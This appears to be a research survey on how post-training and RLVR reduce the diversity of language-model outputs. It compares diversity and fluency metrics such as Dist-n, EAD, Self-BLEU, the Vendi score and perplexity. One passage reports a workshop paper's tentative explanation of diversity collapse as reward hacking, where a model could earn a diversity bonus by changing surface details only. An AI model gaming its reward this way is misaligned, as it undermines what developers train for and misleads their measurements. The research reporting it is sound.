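Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. The estimates for different values of $k$ come from the same answers, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves really cross. Yang's test requires evidence both that the RLVR model leads its base model at small $k$ and that it trails at large $k$. At the usual limits on answer length, one of the nine models narrowly passed, and none did after Yang corrected for testing several models.

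The length limits distorted the comparison. An answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, and a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of one base model's answers but only 12.2% of its trained version's. That limit hid a real loss. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves didn't cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed without statistical support at 16,000, and crossed with statistical support at 32,000.

With the longest limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two trained 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model within about 60 attempts. For two seven-billion-parameter models, the evidence did not support a loss. Yang also trained four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and measured up to 4,096 attempts. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while a version trained with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. Many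 published crossings are therefore weak evidence of lost capability, but small models can clearly suffer a real loss.

Training can also add solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RLVR, though the model stopped solving a growing number of other problems. Some of these gains could be luck, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A second experiment provides better evidence. It used only problems where all eight training attempts had failed, and it raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

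A theorem in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) helps reconcile these results. After many attempts, nearly all the easy problems have been solved, so pass@k depends mainly on the hardest ones. Under the theorem, if the losses from training extend far enough into those hard problems, the base model must eventually overtake the trained one; otherwise it need not. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) accordingly recommends preserving entropy on borderline problems while letting it fall on easy ones.

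Changing the training objective may avoid the trade-off. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li et al. propose a penalty that uses samples from the original model, so training keeps returning to answers the model used to give. Both pass@1 and pass@k improved in their experiments, and the models kept skills that ordinary RLVR made them forget.

### Random numbers, games and poems

For some tasks, a predictable answer is a bad one even if the user asks only once. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions at each of two sizes. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. All the post-trained models favoured 7, and Meta's own Instruct models gave it most of the time. The base models favoured it only slightly. The post-trained models scored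 roughly ten times worse or more on a standard measure of unevenness.

In rock paper scissors and a version of hide-and-seek, each model played against a program that had access to its probabilities and could play against its most likely move. The table shows the percentage of rounds the 70-billion-parameter models won minus the percentage they lost.

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
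|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full post-training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's Instruct model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused much of the decline in hide-and-seek performance, before any preference training. A human opponent would have to guess the model's probabilities from earlier rounds, so the practical disadvantage would probably be smaller. Software can also supply random numbers to a model that needs them, as West and Potts acknowledge.

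No such tool exists for poetry, so crowdworkers compared four-line poems by the base model and two post-trained models on four topics. They rated the base model's poem most original on every topic, and a post-trained model's poem most pleasant. When asked which poem they preferred, they chose the base model's on one topic and a post-trained model's on the other three. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08).

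Four contests is a small sample, and an odd poem may seem original without being good. But if raters favor pleasantness in preference training as they did here, training on their choices will do little to preserve originality.

### The same ideas from many models

A user who finds one model repetitive can try another, but this helps only if the other model produces different ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and drew 50 answers to each. They measured similarity by comparing sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), with 1 as the maximum. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two Qwen models gave exactly the same one.

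The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Answers from 25 models formed two main clusters on a two-dimensional map, a larger one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarity scores lack a fair baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. But two answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ. In Jiang and colleagues' data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. The current version of *Artificial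 Hivemind* describes the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

For the time metaphor, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had another model label each comparison. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and the weaver in 13.6%, with some answers offering several metaphors. Many rarer images also appeared, including a candle and a glacier. The answers were more varied than two clusters would suggest, but most still included the river.

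Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers than models. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and people might well choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from language models.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, get around part of the problem by comparing models with themselves. They drew at least 30 usable answers to each of 279 requests from 18 models, then measured the distance between answers in 25 ways. For each measure, they calculated

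$$N = \frac{d_{\text{random}} - d_{\text{between}}}{d_{\text{random}} - d_{\text{within}}}$$

where the distances are between random answers to any requests, answers to the same request from different models, and answers to the same request from one model. If $N$ is 1, switching models gives no more variety than asking the same model again. With embeddings, the three distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, so $N$ was about 0.905. For BLEU, which measures shared wording, it was only 0.341. The models said similar things in different words.

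Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Of the 22 measures that changed significantly within models, 17 showed that each model's answers had become more alike. Between models, 14 of the 21 significant changes were towards greater difference.

That is only mildly reassuring about the range of ideas. The largest increase, 169%, was in how models end their answers, which has little to do with ideas. The two measures closest to content gave opposite results. The distance between models fell by 10.0% when Qiu and colleagues compared embeddings of whole answers and rose by 9.6% when they matched answers sentence by sentence. The families also changed in size and design over the period, so the trend has no single clear cause.

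Models can have more varied ideas without getting worse at their tasks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiplied each answer's reward by a measure of how much it differed from the other samples. They call the method DARLING and compared it with ordinary GRPO:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Distinct answers per prompt | Distinct four-word sequences | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
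|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |

GRPO removed more than half of the distinct answers while barely changing the variety of the wording. DARLING avoided that loss and won more often on quality. Its diversity score may be somewhat inflated, because the classifiers used in training and testing learned from the same human labels. In one published example, the original 70-billion-parameter model was asked four times for a shop that sells leather wallets and said Amazon every time, while the DARLING version named three different brands.

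### Gone, rare, or available with another prompt

Researchers say that a model has "lost" an answer when it can't produce the answer, when it produces it too rarely for anyone to see, or when it still produces it readily if someone words the request differently. These cases call for different remedies, but a single diversity score can't distinguish them.

Whether a rare ability shows up depends partly on how many times the model tries. In Yang's example, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance of solving it within 256. If training lowers the rate to once in ten thousand, the chance falls to 2.5%. The ability still exists, but you would need about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing it. Raising the temperature can make rare answers more common, but West and Potts found that the post-trained models' bias in choosing numbers persisted after they adjusted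 the temperature to account for entropy.

No number of failures proves that an ability is gone. Even 4,096 failures show only that the success rate is probably below 0.07%. A more direct test is to give the model the beginning of a correct solution and see whether it can finish. Yang did this with problems that a base model solved but its trained version never did. These made up 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, and they accounted for the trained models' whole deficit at large $k$. On these problems, the trained models usually repeated one wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake.

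The trained models still failed on most of these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning to start from. That is much closer to a lost ability than to bad luck in sampling, although a little retraining might restore it. Other problems that had been just as hard for the base model became several times easier. The base model had solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts; after training, the count rose to 105 for one and fell to 0 for the other.

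Changing the prompt can reveal variety that repeated sampling doesn't. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers at once, the fully post-trained 70-billion-parameter Tulu model spread its answers more evenly across the possible numbers than the base model did. But post-trained models most often gave ten different numbers, which a truly random process would do only about once in 650 tries, so the more even spread did not mean the choices were random.

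Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, on twelve topics. All five made the answers' embeddings more varied. When they told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and about twice as many answers were too unclear to classify. The models used their most common metaphor less often, but they may not have been able to produce many more ideas.

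## Which diversity measures show what perplexity hides?

A model can repeat itself within one text, across its answers to one prompt, or across its answers to different prompts. Any of these can make the output easier to predict, which improves generated-text perplexity. To find the repetition, a researcher must choose both a measure and the texts to apply it to.

To measure variety among answers to one prompt, researchers usually sample several answers, score them as a group, and average the scores over many prompts. Karouzos and colleagues did this, so their results on Olmo 3 don't show whether answers to different prompts became more alike. Testing that requires sampling one answer to each of many prompts and scoring all the answers as a single group. This second test matters after safety training because a model can learn to give the same refusal to every harmful request.

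### Counting words and phrases

Dist-1, the diversity measure in the UniDetox experiments, divides the number of distinct words by the total number of words. Dist-n does the same for sequences of $n$ words. Repetition within an answer and repetition between answers both lower the score, which is why lexical diversity could rise in Olmo 3 while its stories became more alike.

Dist-1, which linguists call the type-token ratio, is the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. Psychologists used it in the 1940s to study children with communication disorders, and found that it fell as a child spoke more. It falls because every word adds to the total, but only new words add to the distinct count. A safety intervention that shortens a model's answers can therefore raise Dist-1 without making the answers more varied.

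Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD. For $N$ distinct words among $C$ words in total, with a vocabulary of $V$ words,

$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

EAD's denominator is the expected number of distinct words in $C$ random draws if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely. On a set of everyday dialogues, two systems had the same Dist-1 of 2.35%, but one wrote longer replies. That system had the higher EAD, 5.23% to 4.80%, and people also rated its replies more diverse. Across ten systems, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.62 for EAD and 0.42 for Dist-1. On film subtitles, the difference was smaller, with 0.65 for EAD and 0.62 for Dist-1.

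EAD does little to correct for length in the small groups of answers that researchers usually compare, although *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as independent of length. With a vocabulary of 30,522, the expected number of distinct words in 54,000 draws is about 25,300, so EAD is more than double Dist-1. In 1,000 draws the expected number is 984, so the two scores are almost the same. If a story has 400 distinct words in its first 1,000 and 650 in its first 2,000, Dist-1 falls by 19% between those points and EAD falls by 17%. Liu and colleagues themselves found that EAD declined with length on text from Twitter, and they advise checking it on the training data first.

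Counting distinct words in equal amounts of text is more reliable. *Open CDLM* (Jiang et al.) did this for several diffusion models, using 705,115 words from each. A sample of human web text of the same size contained about 42,600 distinct words, while output from one model, ELF, contained about 17,000. ELF had the best generated-text perplexity of all the models compared, at 7.30, against about 15 for human text.

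Self-BLEU measures how much phrasing a model's outputs share, so a high value means the outputs are alike. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many short phrases a text has in common with a reference, and it uses the model's other outputs as the references. Franca and Tong measured a Self-BLEU of 0.050 on human web text and 0.545 on text from CoBit-M, a diffusion model. CoBit-M's generated-text perplexity was 19.3, close to the human text's 17.1, so perplexity barely reflected the shared phrasing. More sampling steps improved CoBit-M's perplexity but raised its Self-BLEU.

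Self-BLEU can't detect repetition within a single text or recognize when texts express the same idea in different words. It is also slow on large sets, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of texts.

The compression ratio takes less compute. A researcher joins the texts into one file, compresses it with a program such as gzip, and divides the original size by the compressed size. The program replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text gives a high ratio. Like Dist-n, the ratio does not separate repetition within texts from repetition between them, and it does not detect paraphrase. The order of the texts also affects the ratio, because gzip finds repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 5,000 English words.

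Franca and Tong also use compression to look for missing kinds of text. They fit one compressor to human writing and another to a model's output, then measure how many extra bits each needs to encode the other's text. For a version of ELF, the compressor fitted to human writing needed only 0.050 extra bits per byte on the model's output, while the one fitted to the model's output needed 0.181 on human writing. So the output resembled human text but lacked some of its variety. But the method uses at most two and a half characters of context, so it can't show which ideas are missing.

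### Word entropy and the three-text result

Studies of diffusion models often report word entropy alongside generated-text perplexity as a safeguard against collapse. They calculate the proportion of a text that each word or token makes up, compute the entropy of those proportions, and average the result over all the texts. A text that loops has low word entropy, so the measure can detect loops.

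Word entropy doesn't measure variety between texts, because it is calculated separately for each text. Franca and Tong illustrated this with a program that lists the 400 most common tokens in the same order every time. The program's word entropy was 5.93, higher than the 5.48 of human text, and its generated-text perplexity was fairly good, at 19.6.

In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues proved the stronger result that, for any generator that writes texts of one fixed length, another generator can exactly match its generated-text perplexity and mean word entropy while producing at most three of those texts.

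To see why, plot every text as a point, with its log perplexity on one axis and its word entropy on the other. The generator's two averages are also a point, somewhere among the others. Any such average lies inside a triangle (or on its edge) with three of the texts at its corners, so some mixture of those three texts has the same averages. Suppose a generator with millions of possible outputs has a log perplexity of 3.0 and a mean word entropy of 5.4. Three of its texts have these values:

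| Text | Log perplexity | Word entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| B | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| C | 3.0 | 5.7 |

A program that picks A, B or C at random with equal probability also averages 3.0 and 5.4. Drawing more samples wouldn't distinguish it from the original generator on these scores, because a larger sample only gives more precise estimates of the same two averages. The texts must have equal lengths because generated-text perplexity, unlike mean word entropy, gives longer texts more weight.

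Position-wise entropy compares the texts with one another. It takes the first token of every sample and computes the entropy of that collection, does the same for the second token, and so on:

$$H_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} H(p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution of tokens at position $t$ across the samples, and $L$ is the length of the texts. $H_{\text{pos}}$ is zero if all the samples are identical. It is never lower than the generator's true entropy per token, so a low value is good evidence of collapse.

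A high value is much weaker evidence of variety. Suppose a model writes "red red" half the time and "blue blue" the other half. Each position has an entropy of 0.69, which would fit a model with four equally likely texts, but this model writes only two. Franca and Tong built a larger version of this example, with a program that fills half a text with random words and then copies them into the other half. Copying halves the true entropy and leaves position-wise entropy unchanged. When they divided generated-text perplexity by $e^{H_{\text{pos}}}$ to remove the reward for collapse, the copying program scored better than every trained diffusion model.

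Position-wise entropy also depends on how the texts line up. If one of two copies of a story begins with an extra word, the copies will differ at almost every position.

Jiang and colleagues use a related measure that ignores position. They pool the word counts from all the texts, compute the entropy of the pool, and subtract the mean word entropy of the individual texts. The difference was 2.08 for human web text and zero for copies of one passage. It was 0.21 for near-copies of one article that differed only in names and numbers, which a search for exact duplicates would have missed. But it was 2.44, above the human value, for a set in which each text repeated its own first half.

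### Comparing meanings

To compare texts by meaning, researchers usually turn each one into an embedding and measure the angles between the embeddings. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the average embedding distance is

$$D_{\text{emb}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The average embedding distance between pairs of answers is near 0 when the answers all mean the same thing and near 1 when they have nothing in common. It can detect a paraphrase that shares no words with the original, provided the encoder places the two close together. But it can also be high for nonsense, and because it is an average over pairs, it doesn't measure how many different ideas the answers contain.

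Another approach measures diversity with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst's *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) introduced this approach for conversations. In the version that Karouzos and colleagues use, the similarity of two answers is the probability that one implies the other minus the probability that it contradicts it, averaged over both orders. Diversity is 1 minus the mean similarity over all pairs, so it is 0 if all the answers imply each other, 1 if they are unrelated, and 2 if they all contradict each other.

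This measure can detect differences that embeddings may miss, such as "the drug is safe" against "the drug is not safe". But it rewards contradiction more than other kinds of difference, so a model whose answers state inconsistent facts gets a high score. It is also awkward for long answers, because NLI models learn from single sentences. Karouzos and colleagues compared each sentence in one answer with the sentence in the same position in another, so two essays that made the same points in a different order would look unrelated.

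### Two pairs of paraphrases

Suppose someone asks a model four times what a film was like, and it answers:

1. I loved it
2. Truly wonderful
3. Very dull
4. That bored me

The answers express only two opinions, but their ten words are all different, so Dist-1 is 10/10, its maximum. Self-BLEU is zero because no two answers share a phrase.

The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng's *The Vendi Score* (2022), estimates the effective number of different items in a set. It begins with a table of similarities between the answers. An ideal similarity measure would give 1 to a pair with the same meaning and 0 to a pair with nothing in common. Dividing the table by the number of answers gives

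$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor. This matrix multiplies $(1,1,0,0)$ by 0.5 and $(0,0,1,1)$ by 0.5. It turns $(1,-1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,-1)$ into zero. The eigenvalues are therefore 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. They sum to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities and take the exponential of their entropy (with $0\log 0$ counted as zero):

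$$\mathrm{Vendi} = e^{-(0.5\log 0.5 \,+\, 0.5\log 0.5)} = e^{0.693} = 2$$

| Ideal scores for four answers | Two opinions, each in two wordings | Four unrelated remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Dist-1, if no word recurs | 1 | 1 |
| Self-BLEU | 0 | 0 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.67 | 1 |
| NLI diversity | 1.33 | 1 |
| Vendi score | 2 | 4 |

NLI diversity is higher in the middle column because the two opinions about the film contradict each other.

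*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves that when similarities are all 0 or 1, each nonzero eigenvalue is the share of the answers that belong to one group. If three of the four answers had praised the film, the eigenvalues would be 0.75 and 0.25 and the score would be 1.75. The paper also defines related scores that give rare items more or less weight. The choice of score matters when a safety intervention removes rare answers. If 15 of 16 answers agree and one differs, the ordinary Vendi score is 1.26, close to the score of 1 for identical answers, while the version that counts nonzero eigenvalues gives 2.

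Real encoders are far from the ideal. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same request typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. If the paraphrases above had a similarity of 0.9 and the other pairs 0.7, the eigenvalues would be 0.825, 0.125, 0.025 and 0.025, and the Vendi score would be 1.83. Four different opinions, all with a similarity of 0.7, would score only 2.18. The more varied set still scores higher, but the score no longer equals the number of different opinions.

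A Vendi score is only as good as the similarities it is calculated from. Karouzos and colleagues calculated their Vendi score and their average distance from the same embeddings, and they point out that agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the computation required also grows with the cube of the number of texts, which is a serious obstacle for 100,000 texts but not for 16 answers.

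### Checking the measures against people

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested diversity measures by producing sets of answers whose diversity they controlled and checking how well each measure tracked that diversity.

One test varied the temperature of a language model between 0.2 and 1.2. In the other, crowdworkers wrote five answers to a prompt, making the content of the answers as different as possible. They then picked one of their answers and rephrased it five times. Both sets had varied wording, but only the first had varied content. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one rephrased set had five ways of saying that nothing much had happened.

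The table gives rank correlations with either the temperature or whether the set had high or low content diversity. "People" means other crowdworkers who rated how diverse each set was.

| Task | What varied | Dist-n | Embedding distance | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | Temperature | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| | Content | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Replies to comments | Temperature | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
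| | Content | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Continuations of three words | Temperature | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Content | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Dist-n was better than people at tracking temperature but much worse at tracking content. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of a text and affects its content less. However, a low-temperature set of outputs can contain exact duplicates, so wording and content often lose variety together. The models were also small by current standards, and the largest was GPT-2 Large.

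People were the best judges of content diversity in all three tasks, but they needed careful instructions. In pilot studies, they gave a set a low diversity rating if its answers were badly written, so Tevet and Berant had them rate quality separately and then ignore it when rating diversity. Rating a whole set worked better than rating every pair for similarity, and cost a third as much.

Tevet and Berant also released McDiv, a larger collection of 6,000 sets. In half of them, they balanced the wording so that Dist-n had no correlation with content diversity. For the replies in this harder half, people's ratings correlated with content diversity at about 0.7, and the best automatic measure at 0.6. Embedding distance is therefore a reasonable test of content for short answers. But the texts in this study were at most a few sentences long, so these results don't guarantee that it works for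 essays or stories.

### Measuring variety by prediction

A base model can itself detect similarities between answers, without a separate encoder. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, have a base model read several answers to the same prompt in a row. If the answers are alike, the later ones become easier to predict. They call their measurement progressive conditional surprise. For the answers $r_1, \dots, r_n$ to a prompt $p$,

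$$a_k = \frac{-\log_2 \theta(r_k \mid r_1,\dots,r_{k-1},p)}{\lVert r_k\rVert}$$

where $\theta$ is the probability under the base model and $\lVert r_k\rVert$ is the answer's length in bytes. They average over many random orders, so that $a_k$ depends on how many answers the model has already read and not on which answer happens to come last. The curve from $a_1$ to $a_n$ drops steeply if the answers share phrases, plots or structure. It stays flat if they have nothing in common.

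Random characters also give a flat curve, at a very high level. To stop noise from counting as diversity, they multiply the last value by a coherence term:

$$D = C \times a_n, \qquad C = 2^{-(h_1+\dots+h_n)/n}$$

Here $h_i$ is the base model's surprisal per byte on answer $i$, without the other answers in context. $C$ is the inverse of a per-byte perplexity on generated text.

In an invented example, the answers average 1 bit of surprise per byte on their own, so $C$ is 0.5. If the last answer still has 0.9 bits per byte after the model has read the others, $D$ is 0.45. If the answers are near-copies and only 0.1 bits per byte remain, $D$ is 0.05. Random characters with 6 bits of surprise per byte would have a $D$ of about 0.09.

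A lower $D$ can mean more overlap between answers or just more predictable prose. When the answers share nothing, $a_n$ equals $h$, the average of the $h_i$, and $D$ becomes $h \times 2^{-h}$, which rises with $h$ up to about 1.44 bits per byte. If each answer becomes more predictable and $h$ falls from 1.2 to 0.7, $D$ falls from 0.52 to 0.43 even though the answers are no more alike than before. Comparing the start of the curve with its end helps to distinguish overlap from predictability.

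Khoriaty and colleagues tested $D$ on McDiv by finding the threshold that best separated sets with high and low content diversity. On three-word continuations, $D$ classified 84.6% of the sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for embedding distance and 74.6% for Dist-n. In the half with balanced wording, the figures were 78.5%, 85.0% and 51.4%. $D$ did worst on story endings in that half, with 63.4% against 80.3% for embedding distance. These results may overstate $D$'s accuracy, since Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing how several candidates performed on this benchmark. $D$ still trailed embedding distance when they used a much larger base model.

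They had fixed the formula before they applied it to Olmo 2, the model family that preceded Olmo 3. They took the seven-billion-parameter model at four stages of training and sampled ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, and NoveltyBench, a test of diversity.

| Olmo 2 stage | $D$ on AlpacaEval | $D$ on NoveltyBench |
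|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about three-quarters of the total fall in $D$ on AlpacaEval and almost two-thirds on NoveltyBench. From the second answer onwards, the curve for every later stage lay below the base model's. This is consistent with a real increase in overlap, though some of the fall could come from more predictable prose. The chat template may also account for part of it, because only the three later models received their prompts in the template.

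EAD and embedding distance agreed with $D$ on these answers. EAD fell here but not in Olmo 3, possibly because Khoriaty and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature and stopped after 100 tokens, which gave the base model less chance to repeat itself.

### Patterns that standard measures can miss

Two stories can differ in their characters, setting and vocabulary and still have the same shape. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examines two aspects of that shape, the emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls over the story) and the type of opening. Diversity in both collapsed after post-training, even with a training method designed to preserve it.

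The paper argues that earlier work judged such methods by lexical and embedding measures, which don't capture these patterns. Its preliminary explanation is reward hacking, in which training exploits a flaw in the reward. Here the flaw would be slight, hidden preferences for certain story patterns, which training amplifies. If that is right, adding a bonus for embedding distance would leave those preferences in the reward, and a model could get the bonus by changing the names and scenery.

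To find this kind of loss, researchers must decide in advance which features matter, then have people or another model label them in each text. The entropy of each feature is then easy to compute, but this method misses losses in any feature that nobody thought to label.

### Choosing and comparing measures

The table lists the kinds of repetition each measure detects among answers to one prompt. The same measures detect repetition across prompts when applied to a set of answers to many prompts, with one answer per prompt.

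| Measure | Loops within a text | Copied wording between texts | Same idea in new words | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean word entropy | Yes | No | No | Unchanged if every text is the same |
| Dist-n, EAD | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on length and mixes two kinds of repetition |
| Self-BLEU | No | Yes | No | Slow on large sets |
| Compression ratio | Yes | Yes, if the copies are close together | No | Depends on the amount and order of text |
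| Position-wise entropy | No | Yes, if the words line up | No | High for some structured repetition |
| Average embedding distance | No | Yes | Mostly | Can be high for nonsense |
| NLI diversity | No | Yes | In short answers | Rewards contradiction |
| Vendi score | No | Yes | Mostly | Only as good as its similarities |
| $C \times a_n$ | Partly | Yes | Partly | Falls when prose becomes more predictable |
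| Labels for chosen features | No | Partly | For those features | Omits anything unlabelled |

A before-and-after comparison needs the same prompts and the same number of answers to each. More answers lower Dist-n, because common words recur. They also raise the upper limits on the Vendi score, which can't exceed the number of texts, and on position-wise entropy, which can't exceed the logarithm of that number. With few answers, models that differ greatly in diversity can get similar scores. For example, suppose each model gives 16 answers, and similarity is 1 for answers with the same idea and 0 otherwise. A model with 100 equally likely ideas then has a Vendi score of about 14 on average, and a model with 1,000 has about 16.

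The temperature and any sampling cutoff should be the same for both versions. If the developers recommend different settings after the intervention, a second comparison at those settings shows what users will get. A higher temperature shouldn't be relied on to restore lost ideas, since Tevet and Berant's results suggest it may restore only varied wording.

Length is the hardest factor to match. Khoriaty and colleagues cut all the answers to a prompt to the same number of bytes, which makes the scores comparable but leaves only the openings. Li and colleagues found that RLHF answers overlap most near the beginning and the end, so this could exaggerate the loss of diversity. Khoriaty and colleagues also dropped 111 of their 300 prompts because the answers would have been cut to fewer than 50 bytes. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is 22 bytes long, so after refusal training the same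 rule would discard the prompts that the model had learned to refuse in one line. Those prompts need a separate count.

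## What tests fluency better than perplexity?

Diversity measures compare answers with one another, and many of them give varied nonsense a high score. Researchers therefore need a separate test of whether the text reads well. Generated-text perplexity is a poor test of this because text can be predictable without being readable. It is better to have samples rated by people, or by a language model whose ratings agree with people's. Comparing the output with human writing adds information about the collection of texts as a whole. Perplexity is still useful for detecting when a model has broken down completely.

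### Word lists with good perplexity

Franca and Tong wrote four simple programs that assemble text from common words and phrases, without any trained model. One repeats the fixed list of 400 common tokens from the previous section until the text has 1,024 tokens. The text begins with words like *the*, *to*, *and* and *of*, and never forms a sentence. The table compares the four programs with human text and two trained diffusion models, using GPT-2 Large as the scorer. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

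| Source of the text | Perplexity | Word entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (OpenWebText) | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a trained model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| MDLM, a trained model | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |
| 400 common tokens in a fixed cycle | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Random words, with the first half copied into the second | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Common five-token phrases in random order | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
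| 64 common tokens in random order | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |

The fixed cycle beats Plaid on both perplexity and word entropy, and all four programs have lower perplexity than MDLM. The cycle runs about two and a half times in each text, so GPT-2 can predict most of the later passes from the first, which probably explains its low perplexity. Shorter cycles repeat more often and have even lower perplexity. Some had perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14, far below that of human text, with word entropy in the normal range for trained models.

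This work concerns diffusion language models, but detoxification papers use the same metric. Lu and colleagues used it for UniDetox, and Yang and colleagues computed it with GPT-2 XL in their work combining detoxification with debiasing. A detoxified model is unlikely to recite a list of common words, but some methods of controlling a model do make it repeat itself, and the fixed cycle scores well because it repeats.

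### Fluency after steering

Macocco and colleagues tested how well perplexity tracks fluency when researchers change a model's behaviour. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models, three from the Qwen3 family and one called SmolLM3, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They compared five interventions:

- Prompting puts an instruction before the user's request.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights on a few hundred examples.
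- ITI shifts activations in a direction learned by a classifier that separates wanted from unwanted text.
- CAA adds the average difference between activations on wanted and unwanted text.
- Linear AcT applies a linear map that moves the activations for unwanted text towards those for wanted text.

The last three are forms of activation steering. In one task, the intervention had to make the model write about a given concept, such as carrots, in response to general prompts like "Tell a story". Each model wrote 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each intervention and each of 60 concepts. In the other task, the intervention had to stop the model from giving toxic answers to prompts designed to provoke them.

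A 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored each text's fluency as 0, 1 or 2. To check these scores, the researchers rated about 1,200 texts themselves without knowing which model or method had produced them. Their fluency score matched the judge's 1,004 times and was at the opposite extreme only 15 times. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 for fluency. It was higher for the presence of the concept (0.78) and for toxicity (0.86), and lower for following the prompt (0.46).

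Steering harmed fluency most. When it made a base model write about the concept, the text often became repetitive and ignored the prompt. Of the three steering methods, CAA best balanced effect and fluency. Instruction-tuned models stayed fluent, but mainly because steering barely changed them. Prompting and fine-tuning introduced concepts more successfully than steering and with less damage, but they were worse at removing toxicity.

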